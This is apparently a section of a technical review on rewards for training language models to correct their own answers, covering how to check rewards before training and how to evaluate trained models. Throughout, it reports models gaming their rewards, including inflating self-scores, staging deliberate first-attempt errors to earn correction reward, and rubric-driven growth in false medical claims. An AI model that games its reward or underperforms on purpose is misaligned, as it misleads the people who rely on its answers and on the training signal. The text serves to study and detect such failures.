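If the model that writes an answer also scores it, the same misconceptions are likely to affect both the answer and the score. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this without any training in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, the model scored the essay and gave feedback as the judge, then revised it as the author. GPT-3.5's scores for its essays rose, while human ratings levelled off and then dropped in the last round. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.

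A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was not simply due to the model being a poor judge of essays. The gap was clear when author and judge had seen the same earlier rounds, and no longer statistically significant when one had seen more rounds than the other. Those models are now old, but the two-attempt task has the same structure, because the model judges its first attempt with everything it wrote still in its context.

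Training on a model's own judgement can still work, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account. In its analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, and each round applies a KL penalty for diverging from the model at the start of that round. When the penalty's coefficient is 1, the optimal update squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

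This happens whichever answer is right. What Fu and colleagues prove is that, after enough rounds and with enough samples, the model will on most problems put nearly all its probability on its own favourite answer, even if it began with little confidence. The proof assumes that

- the range of models that training can produce includes the ideal one;
- the probability of the favourite answer never falls below some fixed minimum;
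- the favourite always leads the runner-up by some fixed margin.

None of these assumptions is about correctness. This kind of training should help where the model's most probable answer is usually right, because it makes the model give that answer more consistently. But it discourages self-correction, since a confident mistake gets a higher reward than the unfamiliar answer that would fix it.

### Harmful and untruthful answers

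Many of the answers that developers most want models to correct, such as dangerous advice or a false claim in a long medical explanation, have no answer key. An early approach was Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using written principles and revised them. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revised answers. This stage used no reward, and the model learned to give the better answer at once rather than to correct a bad one.

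The reward came afterwards. As Wu describes the method, a language model compares pairs of responses, its choices train a reward model, and the reward model's scores guide reinforcement learning. This saves most of the cost of human labels, and Wu cites later work in which it performed about as well as human feedback. But the reward model scores single responses, so a model can score well by giving harmless answers even if it cannot recognise and repair a harmful one. The reward is also learned, so it has the weaknesses that Baldo and colleagues found.

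Recent training runs on medical and counselling questions show how such rewards treat untrue or unsuitable content, although these runs did not train models to revise their answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, frontier models using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale and lowered factual correctness by 0.85. It also made responses longer and increased the number of false claims in them.

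A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, and only 8.6% was for being accurate or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. If such a rubric were used to reward corrections, a model would earn little for deleting a false statement and could earn more for leaving it in place and adding a standard warning.

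The counselling runs had a similar problem with conduct. Between the model's best point and the end of training, its benchmark score for ethical and professional conduct fell from 4.13 to 3.98, and its score for clinical accuracy fell from 3.66 to 3.54. With the evolving penalties, the model finished at 4.32 and 3.73. Penalties may suit this kind of content better than a fixed rubric because a judge only has to detect a fault when it appears, so nobody has to foresee it.

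Even so, it is hard to say how often such a judge is wrong, because measuring $f$ and $g$ requires a trusted verdict on each answer. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses, even though they shared a calibrated rubric.

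## Checking a reward before training

With simple arithmetic, designers could have predicted many of the failures described so far. Before training, a designer can compare the reward with people's ranking of the possible exchanges, calculate the reward some simple bad policies would get, and score transcripts edited to test one term of the reward at a time. The reward in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* is a good one to practise on because its terms for the first answer, the verdict and the final answer interact in ways that are hard to see from the formula.

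### Ranking the possible exchanges

The designer first lists every combination of results that affects the reward, then splits any combination that covers behaviours with an important difference. For example, correcting a real mistake and correcting a staged one should be separate entries even if they receive the same reward. People who understand the intended behaviour then rank the entries without seeing the rewards. Wherever their ranking differs from the order set by the reward, the designer has to decide whether the model could learn to exploit the difference during training.

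In Abbasloo and Cheng's exchange, the first answer, the challenge's answer, the verdict and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes 16 combinations. The table groups these combinations and ranks the groups, with 1 as the best, according to one reasonable reading of the aims of self-correction training.

| Exchange | Rank | Reward if the verdict is correct | Reward if the verdict is incorrect |
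|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answer, kept | 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Wrong first answer, repaired although the challenge was wrong too | 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Wrong first answer, repaired after a valid challenge | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Staged error, then the right answer | 3 | 2.4 or 1.4 | 2.0 or 1.0 |
| Wrong throughout, challenge wrong too | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong throughout, valid challenge refused | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
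| Right first answer, given up for a wrong one | 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the verdicts are equally good, a staged error never earns more than a right first answer. It earns the same when the challenge is also wrong, and 1 less when the challenge is right. But a staged error can earn more if its verdict is better. A model that keeps a right answer but misjudges the challenge gets 2.0, while one that stages an error and judges a wrong challenge correctly gets 2.4.

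The reward is also higher for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for being wrong throughout, and many people would rank these the other way. This is probably harmless, because once the first answer is right, the model can only keep it or change it to a wrong one, and the reward for keeping it is 1.5 higher. The extra reward also reinforces the right first answer, which the designers want.

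Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without the staged errors, the table has 15 pairs of exchanges. The ranking and the rewards for correct verdicts agree on 11 pairs and conflict on two, and each has one tie, which gives a tau of 0.64. In 2025 Calarina Muslimani and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, to help people choose between rewards. But tau does not reflect how much each disagreement matters. Both conflicts here are harmless, while the tie between a kept right answer and an unaided repair, which could let a model stage errors without losing reward, hardly affects the score.

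W. Bradley Knox and colleagues used similar comparisons in their 2021 list of sanity checks for rewards that train self-driving cars. One check is whether a completed trip earns more than staying parked, and staying parked more than a crash. Another is to find the indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward on average. They found flaws in nearly all the published rewards they examined. In self-correction, the indifference point is how sure a model must be of its answer before holding earns more on average than yielding. For Abbasloo and Cheng's reward it is 50%, whether or not the model is also rewarded for its verdict.

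### What bad policies would earn

A reward can rank single exchanges sensibly and still favour a policy that ignores the content of the answers. To check for this, the designer writes down a few such policies, estimates how often each kind of exchange would occur under each one, and adds up the rewards.

Abbasloo and Cheng report most of the numbers needed for this check. Across 256,000 training exchanges, the challenge gave the right answer 43% of the time when the first answer was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, 39.5% of the challenges were right, so about 30% of the first answers must have been right. The table uses this mix to calculate the total for 100 questions. Its last column repeats the calculation for their test, in which 68% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's first answers were right. Unless otherwise noted, the model adopts the challenge's answer if it judges that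 answer right and keeps its own if not.

| Policy | Right final answers, training mix | Reward, training mix | Reward, test mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every challenge wrong and give a new wrong answer | 0 | 26 | 48 |
| Call every challenge wrong and keep the first answer | 30 | 71 | 150 |
| Call every challenge right and adopt its answer | 40 | 77 | 111 |
| Judge 75% of challenges correctly | 46 | 100 | 162 |
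| Judge every challenge correctly | 57 | 127 | 193 |
| Stage an error wherever the first answer would have been right, then judge correctly and give the right answer | 57 | 115 | 158 |

In the training mix, neither policy that treats every challenge alike does well, and a model earns more than both once it judges 53% of the challenges correctly. In the test mix, keeping every answer earns so much that a model has to judge 66% of the challenges correctly to beat it. The reward is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the questions. Abbasloo and Cheng left out questions that the original model got right more than 60% of the time, which therefore also made it easier to teach judgement with this reward. A designer should repeat the calculation for the easiest and hardest training questions, because GRPO compares exchanges about the same question.

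Staging looks unattractive in both columns, but the table assumes perfect verdicts. Let $p$ be the chance that the challenge gives the right answer after a staged error, and let $v_s$ and $v_h$ be the accuracy of the verdicts after staged and honest first answers. If the final answer is right either way, staging earns $2 - p + 0.4\,v_s$ and honesty earns $2 + 0.4\,v_h$. Staging therefore pays only if

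$$0.4\,(v_s - v_h) > p$$

With $p$ at 38%, verdicts would have to become 95 percentage points more accurate after a staged error, which is practically impossible. The same model writes the challenge, so $p$ should be even higher on questions the model can answer.

The incentive changes if the challenge never proposes an answer. Abbasloo and Cheng trained one variant in which a fixed passage criticised every solution in general terms. The answer check counted this as a wrong challenge every time, so $p$ was zero. The model could also always get the verdict right by answering "incorrect". Although the reward formula was unchanged, a staged error followed by the right answer always earned as much as a right first answer.

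### Scoring edited transcripts

Once the reward exists as a program, a designer can take real transcripts, change one thing at a time and score them again. Useful edits for a two-attempt exchange include

- adding an empty reflection or deleting a useful one;
- rewording the second attempt without changing its answer;
- replacing a right first answer with a wrong one and leaving the rest alone;
- reversing the verdict but keeping both answers.

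None of these edits makes the final answer any better, so the designer should be able to explain every increase in reward.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind for *A-RSI*, which trains vision-language models on questions about charts, tables and diagrams, with answers computed by a program. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, the required format adds 0.1, and a response that doesn't end normally with a final answer in that format subtracts 0.3. They wrote seven responses to each of 1,000 training questions, varying the answer, the format and the ending, and scored all 7,000 with the scoring program used in training.

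The right answer scored higher than the wrong one on every question. In general, the worst right answer scores 0.7 and the best wrong answer scores 0.1, so good form can't raise a wrong answer's score to that of a right one. Wrong answers still gained 0.1 from correct formatting and 0.3 from ending normally on all 1,000 questions.

Rewards for the form of a response can influence training whenever all the sampled answers to a question are wrong. In one training period, 196 questions produced responses with different rewards, but only 166 of them produced both right and wrong answers, so the model could learn only about form from the other 30.

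The trained models' results are consistent with this. Qwen3-VL-8B's average on 11 benchmarks rose by 4.40 points. Questions on which it finished its response both before and after training lowered the average by 0.75 points, so the whole gain came from questions where at least one of the two responses didn't end normally. MiMo-VL-7B gained 1.63 points, of which 0.99 came from questions it finished both times. Liu and colleagues don't report a run without the reward for finishing, so they can't say how much of either result that reward caused.

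They also tried to fool the answer check with 16,000 responses whose correct scores they knew. The check failed on 220 of them, all on multiple-choice questions. It accepted responses that began with the right option but then became ambiguous or added unrelated text. A stricter version passed every test. When they used it to rescore 16,000 real responses from training, only one score changed, so the model had not learned to exploit the fault.

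*A-RSI* scores single answers, but the same method works on Abbasloo and Cheng's reward. Reversing the verdict changes the reward by 0.4 whatever the final answer is. A model that refuses a valid challenge therefore loses less reward if it first says the challenge is correct, even though its response then contradicts itself.

An obvious remedy is to reward consistency. Abbasloo and Cheng tried adding a bonus of 0.2 when the final answer was right and followed from the verdict. In one run each, the model's final answers were right on 68.5% of the test questions with the bonus and 72.2% without it. A designer can find a bad incentive by checking a reward on paper, but can't determine that way whether the remedy will help the model learn.

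### When a proxy is unhackable

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined hackability by comparing the proxy with a true reward, an ideal measure of what the designers want. A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy that earns more proxy reward never lowers the true reward. A single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders makes the proxy hackable.

Almost every proxy fails this test. Suppose that both rewards agree on the best and the worst policy, and that each is scaled to give 1 to the best and 0 to the worst. A third policy earns 0.6 of the proxy but only 0.4 of the true reward. Now take a model that follows the best policy half of the time and the worst policy the other half. It earns 0.5 under both rewards, so the true reward favours it over the third policy and the proxy does not. The only way to rule out such a mixture is for every policy to earn the same under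 both scaled rewards, which makes the proxy a copy of the true reward. (A proxy that gives every policy the same reward also counts as unhackable, but a model can't learn from it.)

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general version for tasks with finitely many states. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy or nearly deterministic. A self-correction reward that depends only on the four outcomes can't match a true reward that distinguishes repairs from staged errors, so it is hackable by this definition whatever values it assigns to them. The definition is therefore too strict to help a designer choose between such rewards.

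The definition is more useful for a short list of policies. For any finite list containing policies that behave differently, some informative proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is safe, because a worse result never gets more reward. Rewarding it for only one is unsafe, because cleaning that room then gets more reward than cleaning both of the others. The bad-policy test applies the same definition to a few policies. In the training mix above, more correct final answers always mean more reward, so Abbasloo and Cheng's reward is unhackable on that list if final accuracy is the goal.

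Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that exploit it. They suggest ignoring cases where the training reward rises and the true reward falls only slightly, or giving more weight to policies that training is likely to reach.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its corrected rewards are safe. By this standard, Gemini 1.5 Flash's behaviour collapse wasn't reward hacking if accuracy was the goal, because both of its attempts improved. It could count as reward hacking if the true reward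 also included the ability to correct errors on new problems.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who has a trusted reference reward can measure how far a substitute departs from it. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between rewards that requires no training. They argue that testing a reward by training on it can mislead, because training may fail even when the reward is good, and a bad reward may produce good behaviour until circumstances change. For example, if people prefer A to B to C but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the model will correctly choose A, but once A is unavailable it will choose C, the worst option.

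EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then samples transitions, or steps from one state to the next, from a distribution that the designer chooses, and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards on them. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping, scale or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites. For a reward that depends only on whether the agent reached a goal, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows, no shaping needs removing and the correlation is enough.

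The same simplification applies to a self-correction reward if the whole exchange counts as one step. The version of Wan and colleagues' reward that led a model to stage errors gives 1 for wrong–right and 0.75 for right–right. A safer reference could swap these two values. On the harder set of 100 problems from the first section, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.95 and a distance of 0.16, yet only the first favours staged errors. The distance averages over every kind of difference, so it can be small even if the rewards rank wrong–right and right–right in opposite orders, which is the comparison that matters.

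Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much a model can lose, under the reference reward, by optimising the other one. The loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-d}\,D$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the typical size of the reference reward, $d$ is the discount on later rewards, and $K$ shows how much more common any transition could become after training than it was in the designer's sample. In this example, the limit is about 2.0 even with the most favourable values, $K = 1$ and $d = 0$. Under either reward, the best and worst outcomes (1 and −0.25) are only 1.25 apart, so the guarantee is empty.

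Later measures improve on parts of this. DARD (2022) uses a model of the environment to focus on transitions that could actually happen. STARC (2023) also guarantees the converse, that a large distance implies a real risk of harm. Both still need a reference reward, and anyone who could write one that recognised staged errors could train on that reward instead.

The papers that introduced SCoRe, PAG, CoCoS and Octopus don't report using any of these definitions, distances or rankings to check their rewards, and neither does *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. Abbasloo and Cheng come closest. They compare their trained models' accuracy with that of policies that always keep the first answer or always take the challenge's answer, but they don't compare rewards before training.

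### Short trial runs

If a reward passes these tests, a short training run can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write rewards for agents in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The rewards had two common faults. Some let the agent accumulate bonuses without finishing the task, and others misused the information the environment provided.

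To catch these faults, they trained an agent for 500 episodes and raised an alarm if its average reward was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 20%. The language model then revised the reward, up to three times, before the full run of 3,000 episodes. In one task, agents succeeded 97.6% of the time with a revised reward and 2.3% of the time without an added reward. In another, revising the reward raised the success rate from 31.2% to 86.7%.

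Much of this gain came from telling the language model about common faults, which doesn't require a trial run. When the first draft was written with the same advice, revising it showed no reliable benefit in any of six comparisons. There were also false alarms in simulated running tasks, which have no clear point of success. For self-correction, the designer would need a measure of success that staged errors can't raise, so second-attempt accuracy alone wouldn't be enough.

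The timing of a trial matters too. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copies a partly trained robot controller, trains each copy briefly with a different reward and compares the results on the same measure. While the controller was still weak, these comparisons gave unreliable rankings or favoured a reward for partial progress that later fell behind. On a simulated cabinet task, starting with that reward and then switching to one for the task itself gave a final success rate of 16.3%, compared with 2.2% from using the task reward throughout.

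Neither study trained language models, but a trial of a self-correction reward could mislead in the same way, because the model makes few repairs at the start. Bad behaviour can also take time to appear. Ding and colleagues' model began to stage errors only after about 200 steps, so a trial of 100 steps would probably not have revealed the problem with the reward.

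## Checking what training produced

Training may teach a model to repair its errors, or it may only teach the model to leave its answers unchanged, to give wrong first answers that it can then correct, or to handle one particular request. Papers usually report the net change in accuracy between attempts, which any of these habits can improve.

### What the net change is made of

By Kumar and colleagues' figures, fewer right-to-wrong changes account for 14.4 points of SCoRe's 15.6-point improvement in net change on MATH, and more wrong-to-right changes account for only 1.2, so the model mostly learned to stop changing right answers to wrong ones.

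Much simpler methods could have achieved most of the 15.6-point gain. Copying every first answer would have gained 11.2 points. Self-Refine, which prompts an untrained model to criticise its answer before revising it, did almost as well, with Gemini losing only 1.0 point between attempts.

The gain of 4.4 points over copying is the better evidence of correction. It comes from 29 repairs and seven losses on 500 problems, and its 95% interval is roughly 2 to 7 points for this one trained model.

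The split slightly understates SCoRe's effect on self-correction, because training also improved first attempts, which left fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose. At the untrained model's rates, the trained model would have repaired a wrong answer on 3.9% of problems and lost a right one on 18.0%. The actual figures were 5.8% and 1.4%. By this count, the higher repair rate added 1.9 percentage points and the lower loss rate added 16.6, still the larger share, while the change in first attempts subtracted 2.9.

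The programming results are stronger evidence that SCoRe can teach repair, although the test is small. On HumanEval, the net change improved by 15 problems out of 164, and 12 of those were extra repairs. The untrained model already gained from revising on this test, so copying its first answers would have made the net change worse.

### First attempts against a matched run

A large net change can also come from poor first attempts. To check for this, designers can train a second model to make only one attempt at the same problems, then compare the two models' first attempts. Jiang and colleagues did this with Llama3-8B-Instruct on MATH.

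| Training | First attempt | Final answer | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.6% | −2.1 |
| Single attempts only | 32.4% | 32.4% | 0 |
| Two attempts, plain reward | 33.3% | 35.4% | +2.1 |
| SCoRe | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 |
| Self-Rewarding | 25.0% | 29.4% | +4.4 |
| PAG | 35.1% | 36.7% | +1.6 |

Of the trained models, Self-Rewarding, a method by Wei Xiong and colleagues, has the largest net change but the lowest final accuracy, while PAG has the smallest net change and the highest final accuracy. The Self-Rewarding figures come from that method's own paper, so its training wasn't matched to the others, and its weak first attempts may be unrelated to staged errors. Even so, ranking these methods by net change would nearly reverse their order by final accuracy.

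The matched run also provides a baseline for the second attempt. After training only on single attempts, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still gained 0.8 points when asked to try again. Training in correction therefore doesn't account for all of the 3.0 points it gained on the second attempt with PAG.

Average accuracy can still hide staged errors. If training helps a model solve 3% more problems on the first attempt, but the model stages errors on another 3%, its first-attempt accuracy will match that of the single-attempt model. Comparing the two models on each problem, with many samples from each, would make staged errors easier to detect. A problem is worth inspecting if the single-attempt model almost always solves it but the self-correcting model gets it wrong first and right second.

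### Correcting fixed attempts and its own

Two trained models make different mistakes, so one may correct more of its mistakes only because they are easier to correct. Giving both models the same first attempts removes this difference, but the test then measures something other than self-correction.

Pair-SFT is the clearest example because it made the model better at correcting the original model's attempts but worse at correcting its own. A designer who used only the fixed set would have concluded that training was working.

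Kumar and colleagues' programming results show how much the choice of test can matter. In one test, MBPP-R, a model must repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model.

| Model | Repaired PaLM 2's programs | Net change on its own HumanEval programs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemini 1.0 Pro | 47.3% | +3.0 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | +12.2 |

Pair-SFT and SCoRe are less than a point apart when repairing PaLM 2's programs and 14 points apart when correcting their own. Some of this difference may come from the problems, since the repair test uses MBPP, which both models trained on, while the self-correction test uses HumanEval, which was new to them. The repair test also contains only faulty programs, so it doesn't penalize a model for rewriting every program. Including correct programs would make the test fairer.

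### Rewording the request

A model may learn to respond only to the exact wording of the correction request used in training. Cho and colleagues tested this by rewording CoCoS's request in five ways. Second-attempt accuracy on MBPP fell from 54.2% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 59.4% to 58.6% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 60.4% to 60.2% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

The average drop of 0.8 points is small compared with the accuracies, but not always compared with the gains from correction. Llama gained 2.2 points between attempts with the original wording and 1.4 with the new wordings, a loss of more than a third. All five versions asked for the same thing, so the results don't show how the models would respond to a user who merely sounds doubtful, or one who insists that a right answer is wrong.

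Changing what the request asks for can have a larger effect. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, when Abbasloo and Cheng stopped asking for a verdict on the challenge, final accuracy fell by 4.9 to 6.2 points for the untrained Qwen3-8B and the versions never trained on challenges. If two models received different prompts, an effect of this size could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

They also tested whether instructions alone could make the untrained model behave like the trained one. The most forceful instruction told Qwen3-8B to keep its first answer unless the challenge proved it wrong beyond doubt. This raised the share of correct answers it kept when challenged from 53.4% to 59.5%, while training raised it to 89.4%.

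### Spending the same computation on fresh attempts

Revising an answer takes roughly as much computation as writing a new one, so correction should also do better than extra sampling. With SCoRe, revising 16 solutions beat sampling 32 fresh ones. Jiang and colleagues found a larger advantage for PAG on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where voting over corrected solutions beat voting over fresh ones even when the fresh ones had four times the sampling budget.

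Both comparisons count solutions instead of tokens. PAG also generates a step-by-step check of each solution, which the count leaves out, although it revises only the solutions that the check marks wrong. Fresh samples are a weak baseline if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, as Liu and colleagues found after ordinary reinforcement learning. A vote among answers from a model trained only on single attempts would be a useful second comparison.

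A similar test can show whether a model's verdicts add information. Jiang and colleagues sampled several answers and chose the one PAG most confidently judged correct. This beat a majority vote by about 1 point on MATH and 1.5 points on AIME 2024, so the verdicts contained some information beyond how often an answer appeared.

Extra samples can also reinforce a model's tendency to make an error. Abbasloo and Cheng challenged the untrained Qwen3-8B with arguments written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A majority vote over 64 final answers was 50.2% accurate, compared with 52.3% for single answers. The model already tended to adopt the challenge's answer, and voting made it do so more consistently.

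### The disagreement probe

None of these tests measures whether a model can tell a good reason to change its answer from a bad one. Abbasloo and Cheng designed the disagreement probe to measure this. It has 327 questions, all kept out of training. Of the 17 challengers, 15 are outside models, ranging from a small open Qwen model to GPT-5.6. The other two are the model itself and its untrained version.

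In the results below, the challengers argue against each model's own first answers, not the shared first answers used earlier to compare verdict rewards. The table includes Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, and SCoRe, which they retrained on both models. As before, "holds" covers cases where only the first answer was right, and "yields" covers cases where only the answer in the challenge was right.

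| Training | Qwen3-8B holds | Qwen3-8B yields | Qwen3-8B final | Gemma-2 9B holds | Gemma-2 9B yields | Gemma-2 9B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Single answers only | 50.0% | 83.6% | 63.2% | 21.1% | 92.8% | 51.0% |
| SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

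The untrained models' high yielding rates are poor evidence of judgement, because a model that gives in to every challenge also gives in whenever it should. A model that ignores the content of a challenge should have holding and yielding rates that add up to about 100%. Gemma's add up to 118% and Qwen's to 137%, so both models used the arguments a little but mostly gave in.

#### SCoRe under challenge

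On the nine benchmarks mentioned earlier, SCoRe training raised the accuracy of first answers by 2.0 points for Qwen and 5.9 for Gemma. It hardly changed how often either model gave up a right answer. In a separate measurement with Qwen's own challenges, the SCoRe model gave up a right answer on 12.2% of all questions, compared with 10.3% before training.

The result shows that the skill SCoRe taught in short training runs didn't carry over to a different kind of exchange, but it doesn't show that SCoRe failed at its own task. SCoRe's training included a remark that the solution might contain an error, but never an argument for a different answer, while Abbasloo and Cheng tested every model with challenges. They also trained it for only 250 steps on Qwen and 100 on Gemma, compared with 3,000 in Kumar and colleagues' mathematics run.

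In the setting closest to self-correction, each model writes its own challenge. On Qwen3-8B, final accuracy after one round was 73.1% for Self-Disagreement, 65.2% for SCoRe and 60.0% for the untrained model. Over three rounds, the Self-Disagreement model was right every time on 70.0% of questions and the SCoRe model on 52.9%.

A model could do well here by writing weak challenges. Abbasloo and Cheng ruled this out as the main explanation by having the untrained Qwen write the challenges for the trained models. The Self-Disagreement model got 73.2% right and the SCoRe model 63.3%, almost the same gap as before.

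But arguing with itself barely improved the Self-Disagreement model's answers. Its final accuracy was only 0.4 points above what it would have scored by ignoring the challenge, whereas SCoRe's was 6.1 points below. On the nine benchmarks, the Self-Disagreement version of Qwen averaged 55.6% on first answers and 55.9% on final ones. As with SCoRe on MATH, training mostly removed the harm that reconsidering used to do. The model did benefit from stronger challengers. Against GPT-5.5, its final accuracy was 8.4 points above the better of always keeping its own answer and always taking GPT-5.5's.

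#### Better judgement or more stubbornness

Self-Disagreement made both models reject far more valid challenges. The probe's mix of questions partly hides this problem because, for Qwen, keeping its answer was the right choice more than twice as often as yielding.

In the earlier comparison, where every model received the same first answers and challenges, training raised Qwen's holding by 36.0 points and lowered its yielding by 25.7. At these rates, the trained model does better overall unless the challenge is right in more than 58% of the cases where only the first answer or only the challenge is right. The untrained model would better serve a user who objects only to real mistakes.

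The trained models became better at telling valid challenges from invalid ones, not just more stubborn. AUC is the probability that a valid challenge makes a model switch more often than an invalid one, with 0.5 meaning chance. On the shared exchanges, it rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for Qwen and from 0.60 to 0.86 for Gemma. With SCoRe, it reached 0.76 for Qwen and 0.71 for Gemma, so SCoRe also seems to have improved the models' judgement slightly, although they gave in about as often as before.

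Abbasloo and Cheng also biased the untrained models towards their first answers until those models switched as rarely as the trained ones. When both faced the same outside challenges, the trained models' final accuracy was still 4.4 to 12.4 points higher. The biases Abbasloo and Cheng had chosen in advance were too weak for Qwen, so they added stronger ones afterwards.

In Abbasloo and Cheng's test, a model released by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had merely shifted from yielding toward holding its answers. Its rate of holding was 15.1 points higher than that of Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was trained from, and its rate of yielding was 14.7 points lower, so the average of the two hardly changed. Self-Disagreement raised that average by 5.9 points on the same starting model. The two models had different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the methods.

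#### Controls for hacking

Abbasloo and Cheng ran three checks for ways a model could have exploited their reward.

- **First answers:** training had not made them worse. Compared with models trained only on single answers, the Self-Disagreement models averaged 1.5 points more on Qwen and 0.1 points less on Gemma.
- **Copying:** models that earned a reward for correct verdicts repeated the challenge's answer in 39.3% to 41.9% of cases. A model rewarded only for its first answer did so in 69.3%.
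- **Format:** fewer than 2% of first and final answers were unreadable, except for SCoRe's first attempts on Gemma.

They point out that none of these checks detects stubbornness, since a model that never changed its answer could pass them all. Stubbornness is the failure most worth checking for here, because the trained models ended with a wrong answer in almost half of the cases where they should have yielded.

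Before running the remaining challengers, they also set a limit of 5 points on how much accuracy a model could lose under challenge from GPT-5 mini. The trained Qwen passed, with a 95% interval of −1.5 to +6.1 points for its change in accuracy, while the untrained model failed, with an interval of −28.8 to −13.5. Setting the limit in advance prevented them from choosing one that their model happened to meet. But a model that ignored every challenge would also pass, because its accuracy wouldn't change.

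They also predicted in advance that training would do little for Qwen3-14B, which initially switched away from right answers on only 1.8% of questions. Its final accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.4%, a much smaller gain than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

### Comparing the reward with an independent score

A model's training reward can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving, but Kumar et al. and Cho et al. both chose the version of each model with the highest training reward. If a model has learned to exploit its reward, this rule tends to select the version that exploits it most.

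*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compares rewards with scores from a separate judge. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the structure of the answer and favoured refusals. The judge, a much larger model, compared each model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning and scored both from 0 to 10. For the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the reward kept rising while judged quality fell by an average of 0.98 points. The judge classed 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking.

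Some of those failures might have existed before reinforcement learning. The study therefore looks only at questions on which the reward $r$ rose, and measures

$$\Pr\big[\text{judged as hacking} \mid r(\text{after}) > r(\text{before})\big]$$

In several settings, the hacking rate was higher among answers that had gained reward than among all answers, which suggests that training was creating some of these failures.

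Average scores can hide many such failures. With a better reward that also compared answers with a reference, the 8-billion-parameter model's average quality rose by 0.01 points, but 41.7% of its answers were worse than before.

The same approach could work for self-correction. A designer could find the problems on which a model receives more reward after training than before and examine those exchanges first. If the reward is higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, those exchanges would include any staged error on a problem that the original model got right twice.

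The independent score has to measure something the reward leaves out. A second, stricter check of final answers would not have caught MM-ReCoder's staged errors, which hardly affected its final scores. A model judge also has faults. In this study, the judge belonged to the same Qwen3-VL family as the models it assessed.

### Reading the reasoning

Outcome measures can't prove that an error was staged. When the trained model's first attempt is wrong on a problem that the original model could solve, the error might also be an ordinary mistake or a sign that training damaged a skill. Outcomes also don't show why a model changed its answer.

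Abbasloo and Cheng had three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read exchanges and score the reasoning in each final response from 0 to 3. Zero meant the responding model had given in without a valid argument or merely restated the challenge. The judges didn't see the reference answer, which model had written the response or whether training had taken place. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

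The judges found no genuine reasoning (a score of 2 or 3) in any of the 121 cases where an untrained model gave up a right answer. They also found none in 49.4% of the 89 cases where an untrained model corrected a wrong answer. Checking only the answers would count all 89 as repairs, but in almost half of them the model seems to have given in to a challenge that happened to be right.

The judges also read responses to 350 questions on which models held their answers both before and after training. The share of responses without genuine reasoning was 20.2% before training and 12.6% after. Abbasloo and Cheng don't report the same comparison for corrections, so it's unclear whether the trained models change their answers for better reasons. They also warn that a high score doesn't mean the reasoning is sound, because the judges can't tell good reasoning from reasoning that is only presented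 well.

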